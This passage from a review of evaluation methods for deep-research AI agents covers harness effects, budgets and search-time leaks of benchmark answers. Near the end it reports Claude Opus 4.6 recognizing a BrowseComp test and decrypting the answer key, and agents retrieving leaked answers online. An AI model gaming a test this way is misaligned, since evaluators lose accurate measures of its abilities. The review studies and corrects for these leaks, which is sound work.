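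They kept each agent's own way of working, so the agents still differed in many other ways. Tongyi DeepResearch could make 100 model calls and WebSailor 40, while Search-R1 could search only four times, with three results per search. Tongyi DeepResearch ran without its usual Python, scholarly search and file-reading tools. All four Alibaba agents had a separate 72-billion-parameter model to summarize the pages they opened, but the researchers' own agent did not.

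The scoring also differed. For T-Search, the researchers counted only the evidence in its final list of ten passages, but for most of the other agents they counted everything retrieved, which is more generous. T-Search still led Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, 65.4% to 58.5%, so it probably found more of the evidence there. Tongyi DeepResearch led 70.8% to 61.2% on the English version of SealQA, another set of hard search questions, but the more generous scoring may explain that lead.

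Running every agent in the same loop with the same budget would have been stricter but probably less fair. Tsymboi and colleagues write of their own system that "the harness is part of the model" and warn that the system's quality may change in a different loop.

### Why the commercial products are missing

The closed systems on BrowseComp-Plus are all models that developers can call through an API and supply with a search function. Customers can't replace the search tool in ChatGPT's deep research or in most other finished products. The best-controlled experiments therefore leave out finished products, so buyers learn little from these experiments about the services they pay for.

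Studies that include products usually let them keep their own search. *O-Researcher* (2026) uses the "Commercial" setting of the DeepResearchGym benchmark, in which each system uses its own search service. Huang and colleagues restricted only the models in their own harness to the Wikipedia snapshot, and Bosse and colleagues couldn't connect any product to RetroSearch.

SAGE shows that comparing open-web results with fixed-corpus results can be misleading. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the Gemini models with native search on the open web, where GPT-5 found 71.7% of the single papers and DR Tulu found 42.0%. DR Tulu's score rose to 75.8% when it searched the fixed corpus with BM25. That is higher than GPT-5's score, but the corpus was much smaller than the web and was certain to contain the right paper.

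Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, partly avoided the problem by splitting the task. They took 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research, the 3,815 papers those surveys cite, and the category tree each survey uses to arrange them. They gave seven products only the topic, through the products' own interfaces, and asked them to find and arrange the papers. Separately, they gave newer models the right papers and asked them only to arrange these.

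OpenAI's product, which ran on o3, found 20.9% of the papers, Google's found 15.2% and Grok found 12.8%. The other four each found less than 7%. In a later test of three current products, the best found 25.1%, and the gains came mainly from listing more papers. These figures somewhat understate how well the products did, because a product gets no credit for a good paper that the survey didn't cite.

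Zhang and colleagues graded the arrangement on a scale where random grouping scores about 0% and the experts' grouping scores 100%. The products scored at most 4%, whereas seven models that received the papers scored between 22% and 35% at their lowest reasoning effort. Finding papers therefore looks like the products' main weakness. But no system was tested both ways, so the results don't show how much OpenAI's or Google's product would improve if given the papers. The GPT-4.1 check on BrowseComp-Plus is stronger evidence because it compares the same model, which went from 14.6% to 93.5%.

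OpenAI's deep-research API allowed a stricter test because it accepted a developer's own server in place of web search. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes the closest published attempt. The researchers ran their own search and page-reading servers and connected them to OpenAI's agents through MCP. Before each question, they set the servers to filter out results that could reveal the answer, for example by the title and publication date of the medical review it came from. The agents worked as usual but saw only what the servers let through.

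Those servers still searched the live web, so the documents could change between runs. Connecting the same two functions to a fixed collection would have tested a commercial system on a frozen corpus, but no published study seems to have done this before OpenAI shut the models down. An evaluator could still try it with Google's agent, but would also need to run the agent on the same questions with its normal search, because a poor score might mean only that the agent works badly with an unfamiliar search tool.

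## Experiments that change the harness or the budget

Two harnesses can differ greatly even when they use the same documents and search tool. One may give the model whole pages, while another gives it a few sentences from each. One may let the model continue after its context window fills up, while another ends the run. Researchers measure the effects of these differences by changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed. The more informative experiments use several models, because a harness that helps one model can make another perform worse.

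### Splitting a score into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They then split the variation in scores into four parts. For model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$, the average score is

$$y_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average score over all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average score over all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting $\mu$, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$, so it is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. The last term is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

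If every model runs equally often in every harness, the squared effects add up exactly:

$$SS_{\text{total}}=SS_{\text{model}}+SS_{\text{harness}}+SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{runs}}$$

Dividing each part by the total gives its share of the variation. In this invented example, two models run twice in each of two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59, 61 | 61, 63 | 61 |
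| Model B | 51, 53 | 65, 67 | 59 |
| Average | 56 | 64 | 60 |

Model A scores 8 points higher than Model B in Harness 1 and 4 points lower in Harness 2. The model effects are plus and minus 1, the harness effects plus and minus 4, and the interactions plus and minus 3, and each run is 1 point from its pair's average. Squaring these and adding them over the eight runs gives 8, 128, 72 and 8, for a total of 216. The model therefore accounts for 4% of the total, the harness for 59%, their interaction for 33% and differences between repeated runs for 4%.

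The models differ by 8 points in Harness 1, even though the model share is only 4%. That share reflects only the average difference between the models, and here the gaps in the two harnesses run in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. In a two-by-two table, the better model changes with the harness whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here (3 against 1). An evaluator who uses a single harness measures the sum of the model effect and the interaction and can't separate them.

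In the medical tests, the model accounted for 58% of the variation on average, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. The harness and the interaction together accounted for 15% of the variation in clinical calculations, but 40% in finding one fact in a long patient history, the task most like search. On those histories, GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of the questions correctly in one harness and 80% in another.

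### Search agents in different harnesses

The closest experiment to deep research comes from Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*. They ran three models in three harnesses and kept the document index, the judge model and the context budget the same. The harness from Tongyi DeepResearch has a second model summarize the pages an agent opens. OpenResearcher's lets the agent search, open a page and find text in it, much like a browser. CORE, which the researchers built themselves, returns only the most relevant snippet from each passage and lets the agent ask for the surrounding text. These were the accuracies on BrowseComp-Plus, in percent:

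| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch harness | OpenResearcher harness | CORE harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 80.7 | 87.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.7 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

In the decomposition of these nine scores, the model accounts for 59% of the variation, the harness for 35% and their interaction for 6%. The interaction share includes chance because the table has no repeated runs. The models rank in the same order in all three harnesses, but a league table that mixed harnesses could change that order. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scores 2.4 points higher in CORE than GPT-5.4 does in the Tongyi DeepResearch harness.

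The amount of text each search returns probably explains much of the harness effect. GPT-5.4 searched 4.5 times per question in the Tongyi DeepResearch harness, where the average search returned about 26,300 tokens, and 16.8 times in CORE, where the average was about 3,400.

CORE came first in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but its developers ran the test. It also has a reranker, a model that reorders the search results, so part of its lead comes from better search. The comparison between the other two harnesses has neither problem, and OpenResearcher's did better in eight of the nine.

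On the other two benchmarks, whether Qwen3.8-27B or Tongyi's model scores higher depends on the harness. This is only weak evidence of an interaction between model and harness, because one of the benchmarks has just 57 questions. On that benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B leads by five questions in the Tongyi DeepResearch harness and trails by five or six in the others.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gives stronger evidence. The study ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA and was pre-registered, meaning that Starace fixed the plan in advance. Its regression has a separate term for each pairing of model and harness. Adding up the terms for four of the models gives these values, relative to the study's reference model in Harness 1:

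| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku | −1.76 | −1.09 | −2.60 |

Each of the top three models is first in one harness. Their gaps in Harness 2 and Harness 3 are about the size of the margins of error, so their order there is uncertain. The result for Claude Haiku is much clearer. Moving from Harness 1 to Harness 3 hurts Haiku but helps the three strong models. If the values are log-odds, as is usual for answers marked right or wrong, the move multiplies the reference model's odds of success by 3.6 and cuts Haiku's by more than half.

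The size of these effects depends on which results are included. The reference model's gain from Harness 3 shrinks from 1.29 to 0.08 in a second analysis of what the paper calls the "intersection slice". Wang and colleagues report that the largest accuracy gap between harnesses in Starace's study was 28 points.

### Why wider agent tests disagree

Most harness experiments use coding, office or scientific tasks, and their results seem to contradict one another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the model matters far more than the harness. *DeltaScience* (2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) report the opposite.

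| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 8, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6 | One common harness and three made by the models' developers | 54 benchmarks | Model range 5.2 times the harness range |
| Ou and colleagues | 9, from small models to GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 general ones | Sorting a few dozen records into folders | Model averages span 27.2 points, and no harness's average effect exceeds 0.7 |
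| *DeltaScience* | Pairs of similar strength | 2, compared on one model | 65 scientific problems with limits of 1 to 48 hours | Harness swap worth 11.0 points, model swaps 5.1 to 6.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen for similar coding scores | 3, designed to differ | 100 software repairs | Harness variance 7.8 times the model variance |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A study that includes a very weak model and a very strong one will find a large model effect, however much the harnesses matter. In Wang and colleagues' data on patient histories, harness variance was 0.64 times the model variance with all five models but 1.45 times with only the three in their main table, so leaving out two models reversed the conclusion about which mattered more.

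The same is true of the folder-sorting test. GPT-6 Luna beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 2.5 points, while switching harnesses changes Claude Haiku 4.5's score by as much as 5.3 points. A study that compared only models as close as the two Lunas could have found that the harness matters about as much as the model.

Some pairs of harnesses also differ much more than others. Zhang and colleagues deliberately stripped down their first harness so that it can't shorten a long history or retry a failed tool call. Their third harness can do both and adds several kinds of checking. All three models scored 8.5 to 13.0 points higher with the third harness than with the first. This is good evidence that those features help, but most commercial harnesses already have some of them, so swapping one commercial harness for another may change scores less.

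A harness can affect scores more in long tasks with unusual tools than in a task like sorting a few dozen records into folders, because it has more chances to fail. In *DeltaScience*, the model HY4 scored 38.3 in the harness DSH and 27.3 in CodeBuddy. On the 11 tasks that require planning with specialized chemistry tools, it scored 12.7 in DSH and zero in CodeBuddy, which accounts for about 2 points of the 11-point overall gap. Timeouts explain some of the rest, but an 8.6-point gap remains among the runs that finished on time.

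An average can also hide harness effects, as in the invented table above. If a harness adds 3 points for one model and takes 3 from another, its average effect is zero. The regression behind the 5.2 figure appears to have one term per model and one per harness, so it can't show whether a harness suits some models better than others. Each model also ran in only two harnesses, and each developer's harness ran only that developer's models.

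Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap places between two harnesses, which happened in six of nine comparisons. Six is the largest number possible with three models and three harnesses, but random orderings would give 4.5 on average. Some of the models were only half a point apart, so the count mainly shows that the models were too close to rank.

The same paper collects larger gaps from public leaderboards. On one set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general one, and o4-mini's gap was nearly 48 points. These gaps show how much a poorly suited harness can lower a score. They are weaker evidence of the typical effect, because different teams built the harnesses and a paper arguing that harnesses matter is likely to cite large gaps.

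Comparisons of deep-research products have most of the features that make harness effects large. The leading models are close in strength, the tasks are long, and the companies' software differs in ways that outsiders can't see. The 11-point difference between Qwen3.8 Max's two runs is what one would expect in those conditions, though the documents account for part of it. But when a small open model is compared with a frontier model, the better model will usually win in any reasonable harness.

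### What extra tokens buy

A harness may raise a score just by letting the model do more work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested this on software repairs with seven models and three popular coding harnesses. They also repeated many runs without changing anything, a control that most harness studies lack.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of the outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. Many published harness gains come from single runs, so they may be partly luck.

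Some pairings of model and harness did affect scores. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a set of 445 tasks. When a response reached the length limit, OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue, and nearly all of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than another harness on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

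Costs varied more than scores. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code, but with other models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points.

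The extra tokens come from the instructions that a harness sends with every step, the history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps in it and 104 in Claude Code. An evaluator therefore can't predict a harness's token use from its design alone.

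These results mean that a harness's higher token use isn't evidence of better performance. Extra tokens can still help in web research, where each additional search may turn up a missing fact and where repeated attempts let Google's agent solve more DeepSearchQA prompts.

### One agent or several

Some research systems split a question among several agents, which search separately and report to a lead agent. Such a system usually does more work than a single agent, so a higher score may come from the extra work rather than the division of labor. This could be true of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored slightly higher on DeepSearchQA with subagents.

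*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompts and the final answer. The tasks require combining several facts in sequence. With models from several families, a single agent did as well as or better than multiple agents.

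The paper bases its explanation on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A lead agent that sees only a helper's summary can't learn more about the original evidence than the summary contains. Every handover can therefore lose information, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one context.

This argument is weaker for deep research. A single agent keeps all the evidence only while it fits in the context window, and a broad question may require reading hundreds of pages. The budget also excludes prompts, which hold most of the text a search agent has read. To settle the matter for web research, a test would have to count the text an agent reads as well as its thinking, and include questions whose evidence doesn't fit in one context window.

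### Tokens, turns, time or money

"The same budget" can mean several things, and systems that match on one measure may be far apart on another.

Giving every system the same number of turns favors harnesses that fit more into each turn and disadvantages methods that work in small steps. In the CORE experiment, ten searches would give GPT-5.4 about 263,000 tokens of text in the Tongyi DeepResearch harness and 34,000 in CORE.

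Matching tokens comes closer to matching the work. It works best for comparing one model across several harnesses, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Vuong and colleagues warn that their token counts are comparable only within the same model. An evaluator must also decide whether to count instructions, pages read, hidden reasoning and the work of helper models. Runs with the same cap can still use different numbers of tokens. All three harnesses in that experiment had the same context budget, but on BrowseComp-Plus the typical GPT-5.4 run reached about 93,500 tokens of context in one harness and 42,700 in CORE.

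Giving every system equal time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it favors systems that run several searches at once and penalizes those on slow servers, even though server speed has nothing to do with the model's ability. Liu and Han gave Claude Code twice as long as the other harnesses in most tests on their own servers, because each of its steps took about twice as long there.

Tasks that use fewer tokens can also take longer. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that an industrial benchmark's single-agent tasks used nearly twice as many tokens on average as its multi-agent tasks, but the multi-agent tasks took the longest. The two groups contained different tasks, so this doesn't show which design is more efficient, but it does show that an evaluator who records only tokens can miss long run times.

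How a benchmark scores unfinished runs can change a result as much as the time limit itself. *DeltaScience* gives zero to any run that exceeds its time limit. GLM 5.3 averaged 23.9 under this rule, but 35.6 on the runs that finished without an error. The second figure probably overstates the model's ability, because runs on easier tasks are more likely to finish. Readers still need both figures to distinguish what GLM 5.3 can do from what it does within the time limit.

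Money is the natural unit for a buyer, and it combines model size, token use and search fees in one figure. For a product that runs in a chat window, price and waiting time may be all that an outsider can observe. But prices reflect business decisions as well as computing costs. A harness resends most of the conversation at every step, and vendors discount this repeated text by different amounts. The vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29% of the normal input price for it, and DeepSeek charges 3%. A price change can therefore alter a cost-matched ranking even if neither system changes.

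Testing at a single budget, whatever the unit, gives only one point on a curve and can hide how much a method's lead varies with the budget. *AgentBalance* (2025) tests a method for building teams of agents at four token budgets and four time budgets, and also reports the area under each curve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the method led one rival by 10.1 points (71.9 to 61.8) at the tightest token budget, but led another strong rival by only 1.3 points at the loosest.

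An evaluator could run each deep-research system at three budgets, for example $0.30, $1 and $3 per question, and report the actual tokens, time and number of searches at each. If one system leads at all three, the choice of budget hardly matters. If the ranking changes with the budget, the better system depends on how much the user is willing to spend. A product with a fixed budget can be tested only at that budget, so a fair comparison would run the reasoning model at the same cost.

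### Is a common harness neutral?

Comparing models by running them all in one harness may favor those whose training made them more familiar with it. This objection applies to StepFun's test of Gemini.

Some evidence supports the objection. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the original models varied far less. Wang and colleagues saw a smaller mismatch when they made models call tools through an intermediate function. Qwen3.6-35B kept calling the tools directly by name, and the harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks. The model got the same score but used three times as many tokens.

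Shi and colleagues' 82-task Harbor-Index also seems to support the idea that models do better in a familiar harness. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in the common harness, Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. However, Terminus-2 has no built-in web or image tools, so familiarity can't explain all of the difference. The 8.5-point gap for GPT-5.5 is also only seven tasks, each attempted once.

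Other results go against the objection:

- Tongyi's research model did worst in the harness from its own developers, at 65.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, and reached about 80% in each of the other two.
- GPT-6.1 Sol got its lowest folder-sorting score in OpenAI's Codex, though its scores in all five harnesses were within 2.3 points of each other.
- Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest software repairs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

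These results suggest that a common harness can bias a comparison, but that the bias is often small for strong general models. It's likely to be larger for a model with narrow training or a harness with unusual rules. A model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own harness, so an evaluator can't assume that every model performs worse in a common one.

One response is to test every model in several harnesses and report all the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two meaningfully different harnesses and publishing the harness settings. If the models rank in the same order in every harness, a reader can be fairly confident in that order. GPT-6.1 Sol led in all five of Ou and colleagues' harnesses, which is much better evidence than a win in one. This approach costs more, and the average still depends on which harnesses the evaluator included.

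Another response is to give each model its best harness. This comes closer to measuring what a model can do, but it favors companies that have put more work into their software. It also inflates scores, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. If a model's true score is 60 in each of five harnesses and single runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best of the five runs will average about 62.3. A model with the same true score tried in only one harness will average 60. Choosing each model's harness on practice questions and then scoring the pair on new ones removes this bias.

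Comparing models by their average score over several harnesses can give a different winner than comparing them by their best score. In the folder-sorting test, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash beats Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.9 points on average over five harnesses, but Haiku wins by 0.6 points if each model gets its best harness. Gaps that small may be due to chance, so it is sensible to treat the two models as about equal. When the gap is larger, the average is more useful for choosing a model to put into existing software, because it better reflects performance in ordinary harnesses, while the best score is more useful for estimating a model's limits.

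### When a failure shows that a model lacks a capability

A success in a single harness is more informative than a failure. If a model solves a task without guessing or finding a leaked answer, it can solve that task with that much help from the harness. If it fails, the reason may be the model, the tools, the budget or the way the evaluator collected the answer.

Tongyi's research model answered 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools, 62.6% with a plain search tool, and 80.1% with the full CORE harness. An evaluator who stopped at either of the first two results would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better tools.

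Many harness failures have little to do with finding or understanding information. In Wang and colleagues' tests, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave a usable answer than in how good the answers were. With the same model, answer rates differed by as much as 54 percentage points between two harnesses, while scores on the questions that every harness answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. About one in six answers appeared only in the agent's final message, not in the required file, so a grader that checked only the file would have counted them as missing.

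Small changes to a harness can sometimes fix such failures. The Hermes harness hides its tools behind a search function. When Wang and colleagues turned that function off, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on 12 web tasks rose from 17% to 50%. The sample is small, but the model could clearly do more of the tasks than its first score showed.

A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a model can't do something. The evaluator should check the failed runs for rejected tool calls, missing file readers, responses cut off at a length limit and answers in the wrong place. They should then repeat the test in at least one very different harness, preferably including one that the model's developer recommends, and with a much larger budget. If the score keeps rising with the budget, the model hasn't yet reached its limit.

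Repeated failure across different systems is stronger evidence. All 11 combinations of model and harness in *DeltaScience* scored zero on six of the 65 tasks, with five attempts each. The harness is a less likely explanation because eight different harnesses failed, but the tasks themselves may be flawed. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and about a third were broken, for example because the grader required details that the instructions never mentioned.

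## Audits for answers found online

A success can be as misleading as a failure, because an agent with web access may have found the answer key. Benchmark authors usually publish their questions and answers so that others can run the test. Other people then copy the files to data-hosting sites, discuss hard questions on forums and include examples in papers. An agent that searches for part of a question may find any of these pages.

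Finding answers online during a test differs from the older problem of test questions in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that a leak encountered during a test is specific to one run, by one model in one harness at one time. A benchmark's creators therefore can't vouch for other people's scores on it.

More searching gives an agent more chances to meet a leak. Suppose each page has a probability $q$ of giving away the current answer, independently of the others. An agent that reads $n$ pages then meets at least one leak with probability

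$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$, the chance that a page contains the leaked answer, is 0.1%, an agent that reads 10 pages has a 1% chance of finding the answer and one that reads 100 has a 9.5% chance. A product that reads for half an hour could therefore gain more from leaks than a model that stops after six queries.

What counts as a leak depends on what the test is meant to measure. A medical exam question tests reasoning, so finding the article it came from is a shortcut. On BrowseComp, finding the source article is the task, and the clear leaks are pages that contain both the question and its answer.

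### Scale AI's study of 2025

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three Perplexity agents, including the company's deep-research agent, on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

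On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The share was about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require permission to open, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI developers keep a file out of their training data.

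The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaks had raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. A difference that small could still matter near the top of a ranking, where Han and colleagues note that o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points.

The half-point estimate is probably too low, because the check missed any leaks on other sites. The researchers also limited the agents to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, most noticeably for the deep-research agent on the exam. Later pages evidently helped, though some may have been legitimate sources rather than copies of the test.

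The study gives only mixed evidence that deep-research products encounter leaked answers more often. Perplexity's deep-research agent had the highest rate of the three on GPQA, the lowest on SimpleQA, and about the same rate as the others on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of these agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, the search tool can matter more than the amount of searching.

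### The June 2026 audit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the whole web. They used three detectors:

- **Suspicious links:** a program compares the addresses in the search results with a list of patterns, such as benchmark names and exam-preparation sites.
- **Question text:** a program finds the longest passage that a page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length.
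- **Exposed answers:** a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, flags a page only if it contains the exact question paired with the correct answer.

The answer detector is fairly reliable. On 160 questions that people also checked, it raised no false alarms and caught 83% of the exposed answers. The link detector is much cruder. Its patterns include "test", "quiz" and "question", so it could flag an ordinary page about a blood test.

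Most of the audit used Tongyi DeepResearch, which records every query and page. It covered 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. In the table, "answer exposed" is the percentage of questions for which Tongyi opened a page containing the answer, calculated from the published counts. The other columns give accuracy, also as percentages.

| Benchmark | Answer exposed | Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model | Tongyi, search off | Tongyi, search on | Search on, questions without suspicious links |
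|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7 | 83.6 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| MMLU, medical | 7.7 | 89.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| HLE-149 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 20.8 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate performance by up to 4%. That figure comes from HLE-149, a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The score falls from 24.8% to 20.8% when every question with a suspicious link is left out.

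This is weak evidence that answers found online inflated Tongyi's score. Tongyi opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, and failing all three would have lowered its score by just 2 percentage points. It got 21 of 72 questions right with suspicious links and 16 of 77 without them. Most of that gap comes from questions with a suspicious link but no exposed answer, and with so few questions, the gap could easily be chance.

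On MedQA and MedMCQA, leaving out the questions with suspicious links raises the score, probably because an agent searches longer on hard questions and so finds more suspicious links. Comparing affected questions with clean ones mixes the effect of the leak with the difficulty of the questions. Scale AI's method avoids this problem by blocking the source and repeating the same questions.

MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, offers better evidence. Tongyi got about 95% right when it had opened a page with the answer and about 85% right otherwise. Leaving out the questions with exposed answers lowers its score by roughly 2.5 points. The step-by-step records also suggest that Tongyi used the exposed answers. Its tentative answers were right 19% of the time just before it found an exposed answer and 79% just after, although steps with no answer counted as wrong.

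With search off, Tongyi beat its base model, Qwen3, by 2.2 to 6.7 points, and pages found online can't explain that lead. Turning search on added another 2.3 to 14.9 points. But the audit didn't run Qwen3 with the same search tools, so Tongyi's full 17-point lead on MedMCQA combines the effects of training, search and leaked answers. With those tools, Qwen3 might have found many of the same leaked answers.

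### The commercial agents

Wang and colleagues also ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of the questions. StepFun's Step Deep Research did so for 9%, and Valyu, which draws on curated sources, did so for none.

The 60% leak rate is alarming, but the leaks had little effect on the score, because Gemini already got 97% right without search and 99% with it. On a test where it scored 40% without search, the same leak rate could add dozens of points. An audit therefore needs to report how often leaks occurred and how much they changed the score.

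Tongyi's rate on the full MedQA set was 2.7%. The researchers checked the commercial agents by hand and Tongyi with the judge model, but that difference is unlikely to explain the large gap. Tongyi averaged fewer than seven steps per question, while Google estimates about 80 searches for a typical task, so Gemini may have read far more pages. The two also used different search services, and the audit can't show which of these differences mattered more.

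Curated search can leak answers too, despite Valyu's earlier leak rate of zero. The researchers also tested Valyu on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from abstracts in PubMed, which Valyu can search. The paper gives two different figures for the leak rate on these questions, 65% and 78%.

### A Claude model that recognized its test

In both of these studies, the agents mostly came across leaks while looking for information. On BrowseComp, however, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained the protected answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. Han and colleagues had warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple access controls or encryption.

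In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better detector over its BrowseComp results and found three more unintended solutions in its best single-agent run and 11 in its multi-agent run. It marked the three as wrong. For the 11, it blocked the leaks and repeated the questions, and Claude still got eight right. Each published score fell by only 0.24 points.

Marking every affected answer wrong can be too harsh, as the eight correct answers show, because the system might have solved the question anyway. The three single-agent answers got no second try, so the correction for them may have been slightly too large.

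Anthropic could make these corrections because it had full records of its own runs. An outside tester who sees only a product's final report might never learn that the model had recognized the test.

### Unequal filtering

Evaluators who use their own harness can inspect every result before the model sees it. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked web addresses that matched any of 27 patterns. Some patterns covered whole sites, such as Hugging Face, while others covered a single research paper or forum thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and confirmed cases were marked wrong.

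An evaluator using native search has coarser controls. OpenAI's filter works on whole domains, so blocking one leaked paper on a preprint server also blocks every other paper there, including those the task may legitimately require. OpenAI can return the URL of every page the model consulted, so the evaluator can check the pages later, but they may have changed by then.

The filter may not always work. A user reported on OpenAI's developer forum that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases (*Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*). That is one person's report about one small model, but it's a good reason to check the source list even with the filter on.

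Finished products usually give an evaluator less control. ChatGPT's deep research offers only the list of allowed sites described earlier. Google's table of settings for its Deep Research agent includes none for blocking sites, and summaries of the agent's reasoning are off by default. Filtering the reasoning model as strictly as possible and the product hardly at all gives the product an advantage. Overly broad filters increase that advantage by also blocking pages that are useful to the model.

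### How a small leak reverses a small lead

The amount that leaks add to a score is

$$\text{inflation}=\ell\,(a-b)$$

where $\ell$ is the share of questions with an exposed answer, $a$ is the system's accuracy on those questions with the answer in view, and $b$ is what its accuracy on them would have been otherwise.

In this invented example, a test has 1,000 questions. Without leaks, a reasoning model would get 610 right and a deep-research product would get 600. The evaluator filters the model's searches but can't filter the product's, and the product finds leaked answers to 40 questions online. It gets 38 of those right, but would have solved only 16 without the leaks. This raises its score by $0.04\times(0.95-0.40)$, or 2.2 points, to 62.2%. The product therefore leads the model by 1.2 points, although it would trail by 1.0 without the leaks.

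If the evaluator can identify the 40 questions, there are three ways to correct the result:

| Correction | Product | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the product wrong on all 40 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 2.6 |
| Drop the 40 for both systems (the model had 17 right) | 60.8% | 61.8% | 0.9 |
| Block the leaks and rerun the product on the 40 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 1.0 |

All three methods put the reasoning model back ahead of the commercial agent, but the first exaggerates its lead. None of them is possible if the agent doesn't show which pages it read, and the third also requires a working filter.

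### Which remedies fit which systems

| Remedy | Finished product | Model with native search | Evaluator's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
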